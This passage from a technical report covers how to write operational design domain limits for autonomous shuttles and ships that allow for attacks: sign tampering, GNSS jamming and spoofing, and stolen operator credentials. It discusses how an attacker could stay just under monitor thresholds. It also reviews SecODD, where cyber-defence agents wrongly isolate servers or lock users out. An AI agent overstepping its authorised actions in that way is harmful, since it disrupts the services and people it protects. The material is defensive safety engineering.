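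| Onboard software and updates | Any error, including a disabled monitor | Source code and camera feed, supplier, or update system | Sensor noise | Moderate: driving software in simulation |
| Hostile people nearby | Correct perception, but a blocked or provoked vehicle | Presence on the street or water | Ordinary traffic | Moderate: incidents, but few measurements |

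## Deciding which attacks the limits must cover

For each attack in the inventory, whoever writes the limits must choose one of the three answers an adversarially-aware ODD allows. The system can withstand the attack and keep operating safely, or it can detect the attack's effect and escape by leaving normal operation. If it can do neither, another control has to keep the attack out, and the safety case relies on that control. No standard prescribes this choice, but each answer requires the manufacturer to show something different.

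| Choice | What the limits state | What the manufacturer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Withstand | The largest and longest disturbance under which normal operation continues | The system stays safe up to that size and duration |
| Detect and escape | The observable effect that ends normal operation | The monitor notices it in time, and the attack does not also block the fallback |
| Keep out | The control that stops the attack, and who maintains it | The control is strong enough for the assumed attacker, and remains so |

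A single attack can need two answers. For example, a ship might withstand jamming for a few minutes but escape if the jamming lasts longer. It makes sense to try the answers in the order of the table, starting with withstanding the attack, because that doesn't depend on a correct alarm or on someone else's diligence. If no answer works, the manufacturer has to change the design or exclude the places where the attack would do harm.

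### Attacker models

A shuttle that withstands an attack by someone with only a marker pen may not withstand one by a laboratory with a copy of its software. Whoever sets the limits therefore needs an attacker model, a statement of what the assumed attacker wants, knows, can reach and can afford.

In *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, Breier and Hou (2026) distinguish five types of attacker by their access to a vehicle's electronics. An owner has unlimited time with their own vehicle and can buy spare units. A workshop has authorized access for hours or days, and an unauthorized outsider has minutes to hours. An analyst can buy a part of the same type and study it in a laboratory with no time limit. A remote attacker never touches the vehicle but can run code on it.

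An owner who defeats a speed limiter or disables a safety monitor endangers other people. Breier and Hou warn that owners are easy to overlook as attackers, because an attack on one's own vehicle seems to concern nobody else. An ODD can also create a motive for tampering. For example, an operator who loses fares whenever the shuttle stops for rain has a reason to tamper with the rain sensor.

These profiles concern hardware, so a specifier has to add people who never touch the vehicle, such as someone who puts up a sign, operates a transmitter or drives in front. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (TIGARS) recommends pessimistic assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. The TIGARS team analysed a modified golf cart, intended as a taxi on private property, and assumed attackers with sophisticated skills and expert knowledge of the system. An attacker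 can buy a vehicle once it is on sale and practise on it. Few people can buy a container ship to practise on, but an attacker can buy the same satellite receiver that the ship uses.

### From assets to treatment

Carmakers already have a procedure for rating attacks, the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) in ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for vehicle cybersecurity. An attacker might, for example, want the low-speed shuttle to drive past a road closure.

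The team first lists the assets and the property that each must keep. Here the asset is the shuttle's reading of road signs, and the property is integrity, because the reading should match what the road authority put up. A damage scenario describes the harm that results from losing that property. In this example, the shuttle passes the closure and hits a road worker. A threat scenario describes how the property is lost, which here happens when the shuttle accepts an instruction that no road authority gave.

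Attack paths are the ways to bring this about. Someone could put a misleading sign beside the route, drive ahead in a van with the same text on its back, or alter the software that interprets signs. Breier and Hou insist on keeping these methods out of the threat scenario. This helps when setting an ODD, because a single limit on what any sign can make the shuttle do may deal with both the roadside sign and the van.

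The team rates impact on four levels, from negligible to severe, in each of four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), the team has to derive the safety rating from ISO 26262, the standard for hazards caused by malfunctions in road vehicles. The collision with the road worker could be fatal, so its safety impact is severe.

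The attack feasibility rating runs from very low to high. ISO/SAE 21434 does not prescribe a method, but one of its examples adds up points for five factors. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The illustrative scores below compare the person who designs a misleading sign with someone who later prints a copy.

| Factor | Designer | Copier |
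|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a month (4) | Up to a day (0) |
| Expertise | Expert (6) | Layman (0) |
| Knowledge of the system | Restricted (3) | Public (0) |
| Window of opportunity | Easy (1) | Easy (1) |
| Equipment | Standard (0) | Standard (0) |
| Total | 14, medium | 1, high |

Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5. On the standard's example scale, the severe impact gives a value of 4 for the designer and 5 for the copier. If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard suggests taking the highest feasibility among them. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) does this with a tree of attack steps, whose root takes the scores of the most feasible path. Making the software harder to alter would therefore not lower the shuttle's risk value as long as the cardboard sign still works.

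In the last step, treatment, the team can avoid the risk, reduce it, share it or retain it. Avoiding it could mean leaving streets with frequent roadworks out of the ODD. "Reduce" covers all three answers in the choice above, so a team that ends its TARA there still has to decide whether the shuttle drives on, stops or relies on someone else. Sharing the risk with a road authority that inspects its signs may help prevent the attack, whereas an insurer only pays for the injury. Retaining the risk means running the shuttle with a known weakness.

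When the team shares a risk, or retains it because of an assumption, it records the reason as a cybersecurity claim that it can monitor later. A specifier should read these claims first, because each may contain a condition for safe operation that nothing on board checks.

The feasibility rating deserves the most suspicion. Another example method in the standard rates feasibility only by how remote the attacker can be, and gives any attack that needs physical access a rating of very low. Its categories suit computers better than road signs, which aren't connected to a network. A team that classed the attack on the sign as needing physical access would get a risk value of 2 instead of 5.

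Breier and Hou found a similar spread within the points method. They rated an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a component's check on its start-up or update software. Feasibility was very low for the first attacker to develop the method, but low, medium or high for followers, depending on their access. If the attack had major impact, the risk value ranged from 1 to 4 for the same component. They argue that a low rating implies a claim that the component resists attack. A team should therefore rate a follower who copies a known method, and give no credit for resistance until the team has evidence of it. The same rule would suit any control meant to keep an attack out of an ODD.

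The specifier also has to state how strong such a control must be. Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, describes a new measure for this called targeted attack feasibility, the rating (for example, "low") that should remain once the controls are in place. It also helps customers and suppliers communicate. The document that defines the measure was still a draft in July 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/SAE DPAS 8475* (2026), and Wooderson expected the measure to appear only in an informative, non-binding annex.

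### From a false position to a wrong turn

While a TARA begins with something worth protecting, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) begins with a loss to prevent and looks for the commands that could cause it. It treats the ship as a control loop in which a controller uses sensor data to maintain a model of the ship's situation and gives commands based on that model. If the model is wrong, a command can be unsafe even though every component works as designed.

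A controller can act unsafely in four ways. It may fail to give a necessary order, give a harmful one, give an order at the wrong time or in the wrong sequence, or stop an order too soon or continue it too long. STPA-Sec, a security version of STPA, applies the same reasoning to attacks.

In *Securing Navigation of Unmanned Maritime Systems* (2018), Omitola, Downes and colleagues used both versions to analyse satellite navigation on uncrewed surface vessels. For each hazard, they wrote a constraint that the navigation module must satisfy, then asked what happens if the module violates it.

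| Attack | Hazard | Constraint on the navigation module | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | A continuous stream of unusable signals | Receive signals accurately and on time | The module does not mitigate the jamming and loses its position data |
| Spoofing | Someone has altered the satellite information | Assure the integrity of the signals | The module accepts altered data |
| Replay | Someone rebroadcasts genuine signals after a delay | Assure the integrity of the signals | The module accepts delayed data and makes errors |

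The analysis applies the same constraint to spoofing, replay and signals that nobody altered on purpose. The vessel has to reject a bad position whatever its cause, so a limit on position integrity covers all three. Omitola and colleagues also list people's over-reliance on satellite data as a hazard, and their constraint for it requires other accurate sources of position and time to be available.

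The published tables stop at the navigation module. Their unsafe control actions are failures to protect data, and none is a steering order. To set a ship's limits, the specifier has to trace the error through to the rudder. Suppose that a spoofer shifts the reported position 300 m to the east while the ship is in a channel that runs north. The autopilot steers west to compensate and puts the ship on a shoal. On the open sea, the same order would waste a little fuel. The ship's tolerance for disagreement between its position sources should therefore depend on the distance to the nearest danger. A single figure for the whole voyage would be either too loose in port or needlessly strict at sea.

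STPA gives no feasibility ratings, so it cannot show whether the assumed attacker could carry out the attack. A TARA can show this, but it may miss that an attack is harmless in one place and disastrous in another. The two are worth using together for an ODD.

### Four attacks and four decisions

The shuttle cannot escape an altered road sign if its ODD monitor classifies the sign as genuine. Keeping misleading signs out would require someone to control every wall and parked van along the route. The shuttle therefore has to withstand them, and the simplest way is to limit how signs affect its driving. Signs could make the shuttle more cautious but never less, and it could decide that it is safe to proceed using only its map and obstacle sensors. A false "Road Closed" sign could still stop it, so the manufacturer also has to show that it stops somewhere tolerable. The TIGARS team counted frequent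 unnecessary emergency stops as a hazard in their own right, and noted that stopping in the centre of a junction could be dangerous.

The standard that applies to a hazard depends on whether someone caused it deliberately. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers hazards that arise when a driving function's specification or performance is insufficient, even though nothing has broken. A typical example is a camera misreading a sign because of mud. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so another team may be responsible if someone causes the same misreading with paint, but the shuttle needs the same protection in both cases.

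A ship approaching port can withstand GNSS jamming for as long as its position estimate is accurate enough. Suppose the ship has 80 m of safe water on either side, its position is accurate to 20 m when jamming starts, and the error then grows by up to 10 m a minute. After six minutes, the ship could be at the edge of the safe water. If its fallback takes two minutes, the fallback must begin within four minutes of the start of jamming. Interference can last for hours, so the ship cannot rely on it ending in time.

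Fixing the ship's position by radar against a charted shoreline could stop the error from growing, if the radar works without satellite time. Without such fixes, the ship must withstand jamming for four minutes on this approach and then escape. The ship's operator cannot prevent jamming from the shore, but can forbid the ship to enter the channel if jamming has already begun.

**Stolen remote-operator credentials** let a thief send commands that look genuine. The ship can refuse some of them, such as an order to cross a charted depth limit, whoever sends it. It can hardly refuse an order to stop, even though stopping in a traffic lane could be dangerous. If its fallback is to ask the ROC for help, the thief may be the one who answers. The main defence is therefore to keep the thief out, and the safety case has to specify the login checks, the people who run them and the time they need to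 block a stolen account. A ship at 12 knots covers about 3.7 km in ten minutes, so a ten-minute response is too slow near the coast.

Designers can use Breier and Hou's idea of path dominance to decide what to fix first. One path dominates another if it causes at least as much damage and requires no more from the attacker on any of the five factors. Using a stolen password is likely to dominate attacking the link's encryption, so stronger encryption won't help until the login is more secure. Of the ten published attacks on automotive components that Breier and Hou reviewed, seven included a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, and only four included an attack on a cryptographic computation.

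If another driver boxes the shuttle in, it can withstand this at first by standing still safely, as it would in a traffic jam. After a set time without progress, it should leave normal operation and call a person, who can speak to the passengers or alert the police. The shuttle doesn't need to work out whether the other driver is malicious. Guards could keep such drivers out of a fenced site, but nobody can keep them off a public road.

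ISO 21448 includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. It is unclear how to classify a hostile driver in another car, because that driver is not using the system. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) proposes a definition of loss that would still count the outcome, regardless of who is to blame. The definition also includes harm to the surroundings. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, and a shuttle that someone has boxed in can also block a fire engine.

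### The clause "no attacker present"

A manufacturer could try to avoid all of these decisions by adding the condition "no attacker present" to the ODD. The motive is reasonable, because no vehicle can withstand every attack and an honest manufacturer should say so. The condition looks like "no snow", and it is either true or false at any given moment.

A camera can detect snow, and a dispatcher can see it from the window, but neither the vehicle nor its operator can observe that no attacker is present, least of all during spoofing. The attacker may also have put up a sign last week or tampered with an update last year, and since left. Read literally, the clause would also suspend the safety claim for a harmless attacker, such as a van driver whose jammer is meant only to hide the van from an employer and has no effect on the shuttle.

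The clause also means that no successful attack can count as evidence against the manufacturer's safety claim. If a spoofed shuttle leaves its route and hits someone, an attacker was present, so the shuttle was outside its ODD and the claim that it is safe inside the ODD still stands. The clause gives the monitor nothing to measure, so the shuttle never begins its fallback, and the operator has accepted a condition they cannot check.

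Koopman and Widen argue that an ordinary aircraft relies on a pilot to avoid extreme weather, but without a human driver something else has to enforce the operating limits, by default the vehicle itself. The vehicle cannot enforce a limit that it cannot observe, so the specifier can replace the clause with observable effects, such as disagreement between position sources, and with named controls for attacks that have no observable effect. If neither is possible for an attack, the ODD should state that weakness so that the authority can decide whether to accept it.

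### Whether attacks belong in an ODD at all

ISO 21448 leaves attacks to a separate security process, and ISO's approved project to revise the standard keeps the exclusions. This separation is reasonable because threats can change within weeks, while an approved ODD should last much longer. Security engineers have the skills to deal with attacks, and many countries already legally require carmakers to run a security process. If an ODD lists tolerated disturbances, attackers can also use it to learn what they need to exceed.

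The TIGARS team takes the opposite position, known as security-informed safety, which holds that a safety case is incomplete if it ignores attack. They tested the idea with a Hazop, a workshop method in which engineers go through a system's data flows and ask what could go wrong with each. The golf cart could lose its camera image because of a hardware failure or because someone tampered with the lens, and both led to the same unnecessary stop. The team recommended checks on the camera feed and on image quality, which serve against both causes. BSI's *PAS 11281* (2018), a British code of practice for connected vehicles, summarizes the position as "if it's not secure, it's not safe". Robin Bloomfield worked on both documents, so the code is not independent support. The revised code, BSI's *PAS 11281* (2026), explicitly includes physical security risks, so it is relevant to hostile people near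 the vehicle.

Even with a separate security process, the ODD needs limits for jamming and other attacks that the system has to withstand or escape. The monitor needs a limit to compare with the current conditions, and the operator needs to know what the vehicle will do when it reaches that limit. Supporters of a separate process can argue that the TIGARS conclusion concerns the safety case, not the ODD, and that the safety case could cite the security team's work without changing the ODD. That is enough for stolen credentials, because the shuttle or ship cannot check the control anyway.

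Keeping safety and security work separate also requires a reliable handover between the teams. BSI's *Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (2025) lists assumptions that have consequences, including that a safety sign-off always implies an adequate security sign-off. *Managing tensions between security, safety, and human factors requirements analyses*, from the British defence laboratory Dstl, recommends a route for escalating requirements that fall outside a team's scope. The altered sign is an obvious candidate for escalation, since each team could regard it as the other's problem. SCSC's *Security Informed Safety* (2025) notes that teams wanting to combine their work have little guidance on how to structure a joint safety and security argument.

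Koopman and Widen remove the restriction to a defined environment from their definition of a safety case, because nobody can fully characterize a public road or assume that it stays the same. They require the vehicle to be acceptably safe in the real environment, even when it has to respond to being outside its limits. On this view, the vehicle must still be acceptably safe during an attack that its ODD excludes.

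Koopman and Widen ask for an acceptably safe response outside the limits, not for normal driving to continue. This answers the objection that no vehicle can be safe in every environment, least of all one that an opponent designs. Their approach works for jamming, but if the attacker controls the brakes, no safe response is left, and only a security control that keeps the attacker out can help. Koopman and Widen explain why a safe response is necessary, but not which attacks it has to cover, and they leave open how safety and cybersecurity terms relate.

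Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to the methods engineers might use to choose which attacks to cover. Classic hardware techniques assume that parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software fails systematically, through flaws that engineers can remove only by changing the design or a similar factor. An attacker who finds such a flaw can trigger it at will, so a low failure rate in ordinary traffic does not protect against attack. Khlaaf also criticizes security scoring methods because their results are subjective, but accepts that a threat can count as a type of hazard in a safety assessment. Her ODD categories for AI systems in general include the attack surface and the assets at risk. This is a rare published precedent for including attacks in an ODD, although the categories are for finding risks and do not state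 which attacks a system withstands.

Her risk index still combines the severity of a hazard with its likelihood, though she leaves the estimation of likelihood outside the paper's scope. Frequency data is useful for some attacks. For example, records of interference near a port can help a specifier decide how long a ship should be able to operate without satellite positioning, because most of the ships in those records were probably not targeted individually. For an attack aimed at one particular ship, the specifier has to base the decision on the access the attack requires and the harm it could do.

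## Writing the limits as conditions that can be checked

A monitor can't apply a decision such as "withstand jamming for four minutes, then escape" until someone has defined jamming, when the four minutes start and what the escape consists of. The designer, the test engineer and the approving authority should all reach the same answer when they apply a limit. Researchers have worked out how to write such limits for ordinary conditions, and much of their method also works for attacks. The main difficulty is that the measurement used to check even a precise limit can be false.

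### The ODD as a set of conditions

Shakeri builds an ODD from short statements, each with an attribute, a comparison and a value. The person writing the ODD can negate a statement with "not" and join statements with "and". In his example, a system that may drive only on motorways, without pedestrians, at up to 60 km/h is described by three statements: road type = motorway, pedestrian present = false, and speed < 60 km/h. Even this small translation changed the speed limit, because the original description allows a car to travel at exactly 60 km/h and the third statement does not.

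The operational domain is the set of all possible combinations of attribute values. If the only attributes were road type, with three possible values, and whether a pedestrian is present, there would be six combinations. The ODD is the subset for which the joined statements are true, which in this example is only a motorway without pedestrians. At any moment, the vehicle's sensors supply one combination, which Shakeri calls the current operational domain.

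The specifier also has to decide how to treat attributes that the ODD does not mention. Under Shakeri's "permissive assumption", the ODD allows any value for these attributes. In its concept paper for an ODD language, ASAM recommends considering the opposite default, a restrictive mode in which anything unmentioned is outside the ODD.

The limits have to mention attacks explicitly, because neither default works well for them. If an ODD never mentions spoofing, the permissive default implies that the vehicle is safe under any spoofing. The restrictive default places every spoofed vehicle outside the ODD, which has the same effect as adding the clause "no attacker present".

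### Adding the attacker

Let c be a combination of operating conditions, such as sea area, wind and depth of water. Let A(c) be the set of attacks that the attacker model permits in those conditions, and let S be a safety constraint, such as "the ship stays in the clear water". The adversarially-aware ODD is the set of conditions in which S holds whatever the attacker does:

ODD(A) = { c : S holds for every a in A(c) }

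This formula is a synthesis, not a definition from any standard. A close precedent is *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (Weyns and Andersson, 2023), which defines an ODD as the set of working points at which a system satisfies its requirements and constraints. Its example is a network of battery-powered sensors with radio links that can deliver 30 packets a second under light interference but only 10 under the heaviest interference it supports. The paper attributes the interference to causes such as weather, but a jammer could have the same effect.

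Weyns and Andersson also argue that every system has an ODD, whether or not anyone has written it down. By the same reasoning, a shuttle stays safe under a given attack in a definite set of conditions, which the written limits can describe well or badly.

The set A(c) should always include the option of no attack. If that is its only member, the formula gives the ordinary ODD. If A(c) could be empty, any condition in which the attacker can do nothing would automatically fall within the ODD, even a storm in which the ship is unsafe.

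The words "for every" make this a worst-case definition. A system that survives 99 of 100 permitted attacks doesn't meet it, because the attacker can choose the one it doesn't survive.

Adding attacks to A shrinks the ODD or leaves it unchanged, because any condition that is safe against the longer list is also safe against the shorter one. The ODD can become empty, for example if A includes an attack that controls the brakes for as long as the attacker likes.

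This formula covers all three ways of treating an attack. S must hold during both normal operation and fallback, so it covers withstanding an attack and escaping from it. Keeping an attack out means removing it from A(c). A reviewer should check these removals most closely, because each one can enlarge the ODD on paper without any change to the vehicle. The ODD should therefore name the control that justifies each removal.

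A(c) also needs more detail than the name of an attack. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues that a claim about attacks is meaningful only under an explicit threat model. For AI systems that predict and act over time, it asks what the attacker can access, how many queries they can make, what they can observe, how long the attack persists and whether the system recovers. "Resists spoofing" specifies none of this. "Resists one transmitter within radio range, whose operator knows the alarm threshold and shifts the position by at most 0.5 m/s" specifies much more, and a tester can try it.

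*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) describes a safety argument for a camera system that detects railway track, in which the team decided that A(c) should contain no attacks. The team used the ODD to derive conditions such as sensor noise, poor light, dust on the lens and bad weather. For each condition, the detector's performance had to reach a threshold that reflected how likely and severe the condition was.

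The team required only a written argument that robustness to deliberate attacks was irrelevant. The argument was that the risk analysis had found the likelihood of such attacks negligible, and that even academics question the benefit of testing for them. Experts in safety, AI and railways had to approve the argument.

This wording is better than "no attacker present" because it records the exclusion as a decision that a reviewer can challenge. It still relies on an estimate of likelihood, and would be stronger if it also specified an event that would require the exclusion to be reconsidered, such as a demonstrated attack on a similar camera.

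### From conditions to measurements

The formula refers to the true conditions, but the vehicle has only measurements of them. Shakeri leaves measurement error and time-dependent limits to future work. According to ISO, ISO 34503 does not cover test procedures for ODD attributes. Whoever specifies the ODD therefore has to define how the vehicle will measure each condition, even if nobody tries to falsify the measurements.

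*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) describes a tool that translates a readable ODD into logic for a solver, a program that works out whether a set of statements can all be true together. Its example is a parking assistant that needs a space longer than 12 m on a curve. The ODD excludes a space with puddles or snow if the space is on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. Given a 13 m space on a curve, covered in snow and on the shoulder, the solver correctly placed it outside the ODD. If an attack on the camera changed "snow-covered" to "dry", the solver would reason correctly from the false input and place the same space inside the ODD.

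A limit must be safe in every situation that could have produced the measurement used to check it. For satellite position, this requires a second measurement that the assumed attacker can't also control.

In practice, this means restating each condition as an observable quantity with a threshold, a duration and a response. The values below are illustrative.

| Condition in words | Observable quantity | Threshold | Duration | Response |
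|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite position available | Receiver's status | No valid position | 4 minutes | Begin fallback |
| Satellite position correct | Distance between satellite position and radar fix | 30 m | 60 seconds | Stop using satellite position and steer by radar |
| Remote operator reachable | Time for an authenticated message to reach the ROC and return | 2 seconds | 10 seconds | Slow down and accept no new remote steering orders |

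Requiring a breach to last for a set duration before the monitor responds keeps a single bad reading from ending a voyage, but it also gives an attacker more time to act. The monitor's designer has to balance that delay against the false alarms that a shorter duration would cause.

The limits also need a rule for missing data. ASAM's concept paper requires every situation to be either inside or outside the ODD, with uncertain cases converted to one or the other. For a limit that protects against attack, a missing or outdated measurement should count as over the threshold. Otherwise, an attacker who can't forge the second measurement could block it instead.

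### A hidden obstacle and a speed limit

Suppose an attack on a car's sensors can hide a stationary obstacle for up to 1.5 s. In the worst case, the attack starts just as the obstacle comes into view, and the car begins to brake when the obstacle reappears. The car needs a distance of vt + v²/(2b) to stop, where v is its speed, t is the time the obstacle is hidden and b is the braking rate.

At 30 km/h, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² travels 12.5 m before braking and 8.7 m while braking, about 21 m in total. At 50 km/h, the distances are 20.8 m and 24.1 m, about 45 m in total. With 30 m of sight distance, only the lower speed is safe. Without the attack, the car would need only 24 m to stop from 50 km/h, so that speed would also be safe.

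The highest safe speed at this sight distance falls as the permitted attack gets longer:

| Longest time the attack can hide the obstacle | Highest safe speed with 30 m of sight distance |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 55 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 49 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 38 km/h |
| 3 s | 27 km/h |
| 10 s | 10 km/h |
| No limit | None |

In the last row the ODD is empty, because a car that may never see the obstacle cannot move safely at any speed. These speeds also do not account for the car's normal processing time. Adding half a second for it would raise the distance at 30 km/h to about 25 m, which is still safe.

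The car could hardly measure whether something is hidden, so the specifier can use a limit that the car can check, such as a maximum of 30 km/h wherever the sight distance is at least 30 m. The car then doesn't have to detect this attack. The sight distance should come from a surveyed map, because the camera under attack might overestimate it.

Weather and attack limits have to be set together. On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 2 m/s², it could stop from 38 km/h in 28 m without an attack. On a dry road under attack, it could stop from the same speed in 30 m. On the slippery road under attack, it would need 44 m. A specifier who tested the slippery road and the attack separately would have approved 38 km/h, and the car would have collided when both occurred together.

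The attacker might also hide the obstacle again after it briefly reappears. If the car released the brakes each time, it could reach the obstacle without any single interruption lasting more than 1.5 s. The response therefore has to continue once it has begun. For example, the car could keep braking until two independent sensors both show a clear road.

### A drifting position and a channel

A ship follows a channel with 100 m of clear water on either side of its planned track. A spoofer slowly shifts the ship's satellite position, so the autopilot steers the ship off the track. The ship compares the satellite position with radar fixes and responds when they have differed by more than 30 m for a set time.

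| Part of the distance | With a 60 s delay | With a 120 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| Offset before the disagreement passes the threshold | 30 m | 30 m |
| Further drift at 0.5 m/s during the detection delay | 30 m | 60 m |
| Distance needed for the recovery manoeuvre | 30 m | 30 m |
| Total | 90 m | 120 m |

The 60 s delay leaves 10 m to spare, while the 120 s delay takes the ship 20 m beyond the clear water. The longest delay that keeps the ship in clear water is 80 s.

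An attacker who knows the threshold could hold the ship 29 m off its track indefinitely without causing an alarm. The calculation already allows for this, and the ship would still have 71 m of clear water. A worst-case limit can therefore be safe to publish, provided it does not depend on attackers being unaware of it. This partly answers the objection that published limits help attackers.

The assumed drift of 0.5 m/s is less certain, and at 1 m/s the ship would use 120 m even with the shorter delay. The specifier could show that the autopilot never moves the ship sideways faster than 0.5 m/s, or add a second threshold that triggers an immediate response when the disagreement reaches 60 m. With frequent radar fixes, the second threshold keeps the total at about 90 m however fast the false position moves.

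Radar fixes have errors too. If a fix can be wrong by 5 m, the true offset may already be 35 m when the measured disagreement reaches 30 m, so the total rises to 95 m. An error of 10 m would use up the whole margin.

The same arithmetic gives a threshold for other channels. The delay and the manoeuvre use up 60 m, so with a 10 m margin the threshold is the width of clear water minus 70 m. This gives 30 m in the example and 430 m with 500 m of clear water. If the clear water is 70 m wide or less, no threshold works with that margin, and the channel has to stay outside the ODD unless the ship can detect the attack or recover faster.

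### Languages and methods for writing an ODD

Specifiers can already write limits like these in a form that software can read. OpenODD, the language that grew out of ASAM's concept paper, reached version 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025, according to ASAM (2025). It provides a common data model for ODDs, with versions in YAML (a readable text format), spreadsheets and the language that ASAM uses for test scenarios. The model also covers the operational domain and the current operational domain.

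Several features from the concept paper would help specifiers account for attacks. Limits can depend on each other, so a specifier could set a lower speed limit on slippery roads where the ODD allows for hidden obstacles. Users can also add attributes to an existing list, so a specifier could define "disagreement between position sources" in metres.

The concept paper also compares a vehicle's ODD with the conditions expected in a city. In its example, the city has fog, snow, cyclists and dense traffic that the vehicle can't handle, so the vehicle isn't allowed to drive itself there. A port could make the same comparison for interference. If it expects jamming for up to an hour and a ship can withstand only four minutes, the ship needs another source of position.

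Classifying a situation as inside or outside the ODD does not specify how the vehicle or ship should respond, so the specifier has to record the response separately and link it to the limit. ASAM's description of OpenODD covers operating conditions and rules for including or excluding them, but not an attacker model. The OpenODD concept paper proposes optional ways to express probability and uncertainty, but these suit rain better than a targeted attack, for which the likelihood is often unknown.

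Solver tools can also find contradictions in an ODD before anyone drives the vehicle. Rafie and colleagues checked between 10 and 5,000 situations against ODDs with up to 1,000 variables, and the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. A specifier could also have a solver search for a permitted attack that breaks S. If a complete search found none for a given condition, that condition would belong in the adversarially-aware ODD. The result would depend on how accurately the vehicle is modelled. For example, if the model left out the radar's dependence on satellite time, the search would miss attacks that exploit it.

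*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) uses Pkl, a language Apple developed for configuring software, to turn ISO 34503's attributes into templates with permitted ranges and default values. In the paper's example, the template sets a maximum of 30 for a lane's speed limit, and Pkl rejected an ODD with a value of 31. Changing a value in Pkl creates a new one and leaves the original intact, which protects against accidental changes.

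These checks apply only to what the specifier writes, so they can't detect a false measurement on the road. Checks during operation are still future work. Pkl has no built-in version history, so a manufacturer needs another tool to trace who changed a limit and why. If an attacker edited the template to raise the maximum from 30 to 50, Pkl would accept 50 as valid. The ODD file therefore needs the same protection as the driving software, such as a digital signature that the vehicle checks before using the file.

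Another approach derives the ODD from records of past operation. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, place a bell-shaped function around each recorded state, with a value of 1 at that state that falls towards 0 with distance. They combine the values by subtracting each from 1, multiplying the results and subtracting the product from 1. If two recorded states give a new condition values of 0.6 and 0.5, the combined value is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition is inside the ODD if the combined value reaches a threshold, which they calibrate on records they have held back.

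They tested the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system for which they already knew the ODD. For the system's vertical part, they used 622,110 recorded states and set the threshold to exclude about 10 percent of similar genuine records. More than 99 percent of the test conditions that the method accepted were in the known ODD. But the method accepted only 59 percent of the test conditions that were in the ODD, because the records didn't cover large parts of it.

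This caution is useful when nobody can write down how conditions interact, but it offers little protection against an attacker. Christensen and colleagues point out that their ODD shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If a spoofer put a ship's false position in the middle of a busy shipping lane, that state would score highly. The researchers also haven't tested the effect of wrongly labelled records, so it is unclear how far someone could widen the ODD by tampering with the data.

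The people who set the limits can add records of known attacks as examples of conditions to exclude. In one test with an excluded region of flight conditions, adding examples of conditions to exclude reduced the share of wrongly accepted points from 4.2 to 0.55 percent. The method guarantees exclusion only for the recorded examples, so a new attack may still fall within the limits.

### What SecODD offers

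*SecODD* (October 2026) presents the most developed use of an ODD in security, a Security ODD for cyber-defence agents. This ODD is meant to keep an agent's mistake from shutting down the company's own services.

The Security ODD limits which assets the agent may act on, when it may act, how sensitive the data involved may be and which responses it may use. For each of these, the company lists authorized and forbidden values. For example, an agent may isolate a single computer but not cancel every user's credentials. The permitted actions can also change with context. Strong signs of ransomware, together with a recent check that the system is trustworthy, may temporarily allow the agent to isolate a production server that is normally off limits.

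The agent operates in one of four states: giving advice only, taking actions that people can quickly reverse, taking high-impact actions authorized in advance, or stopped. If information about planned changes to the network is missing or out of date, it returns to giving advice only, because it could mistake an approved change for an attack. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent detects files being renamed in bulk, treats this as ransomware and isolates the server, but the cause is an approved migration that nobody had entered in the limits.

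SecODD measures human oversight as the probability that a qualified person can override the agent within a set time. It estimates this probability from acknowledgement logs, staff rosters and the availability of the override channel. Its example audit checks whether 95 percent of overrides arrive in time and whether at least 95 percent of the required evidence exists.

People who write ODDs for vehicles and ships could borrow several of these ideas. An ODD could list forbidden responses as well as forbidden conditions, for example that a ship must never anchor automatically above a charted cable. A limit that relies on a remote operator could state what share of requests the operator must answer within ten seconds, and the operating company could measure this in drills. The rule for outdated information also transfers well. If a port's warning about interference is a day old, the ship should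 use its stricter limits.

The rule that widens the agent's authority is riskier, because an attacker has a reason to forge any message that can unlock a forbidden action. For a vehicle or ship, it would be safer if outside context could only tighten the limits. Having the agent go back to only giving advice also works less well for a moving vehicle or ship. A network agent can wait for an analyst, but a ship in a channel keeps moving while its operator reads the advice.

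SecODD's only evidence is two invented scenarios, whose pass and fail results illustrate the method but don't measure a working system. In the second scenario, a drifting clock makes valid one-time passwords fail, and the agent mistakes the failures for an attack and locks users out. A ship that sets its clock from satellite signals and uses such passwords might lock out its remote operator when those signals are spoofed. The ship's limits may therefore need a threshold for time as well as position.

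### One limit written out

The entry below records the channel limit from the ship example. Skoglund and colleagues draw on the car industry's functional-safety standard for the administrative details each requirement needs, including a unique identifier, status, criticality, scope and owner. Khlaaf uses her ODD categories as columns in a hazard table, so each hazard has an entry for the part of the system involved and the asset at risk. The remaining fields cover the attacker, the measurement and the response. All the values are illustrative.

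| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and status | POS-07, version 3, awaiting approval |
| Owner | Navigation safety engineer; a security engineer reviews every change |
| Criticality | High: grounding |
| Scope | Approach channel with at least 100 m of clear water on either side of the track |
| Safety constraint | The ship stays in the clear water |
| Asset and attack surface | Ship's position; satellite receiver |
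| Attack covered | False position that makes the ship drift sideways at up to 0.5 m/s |
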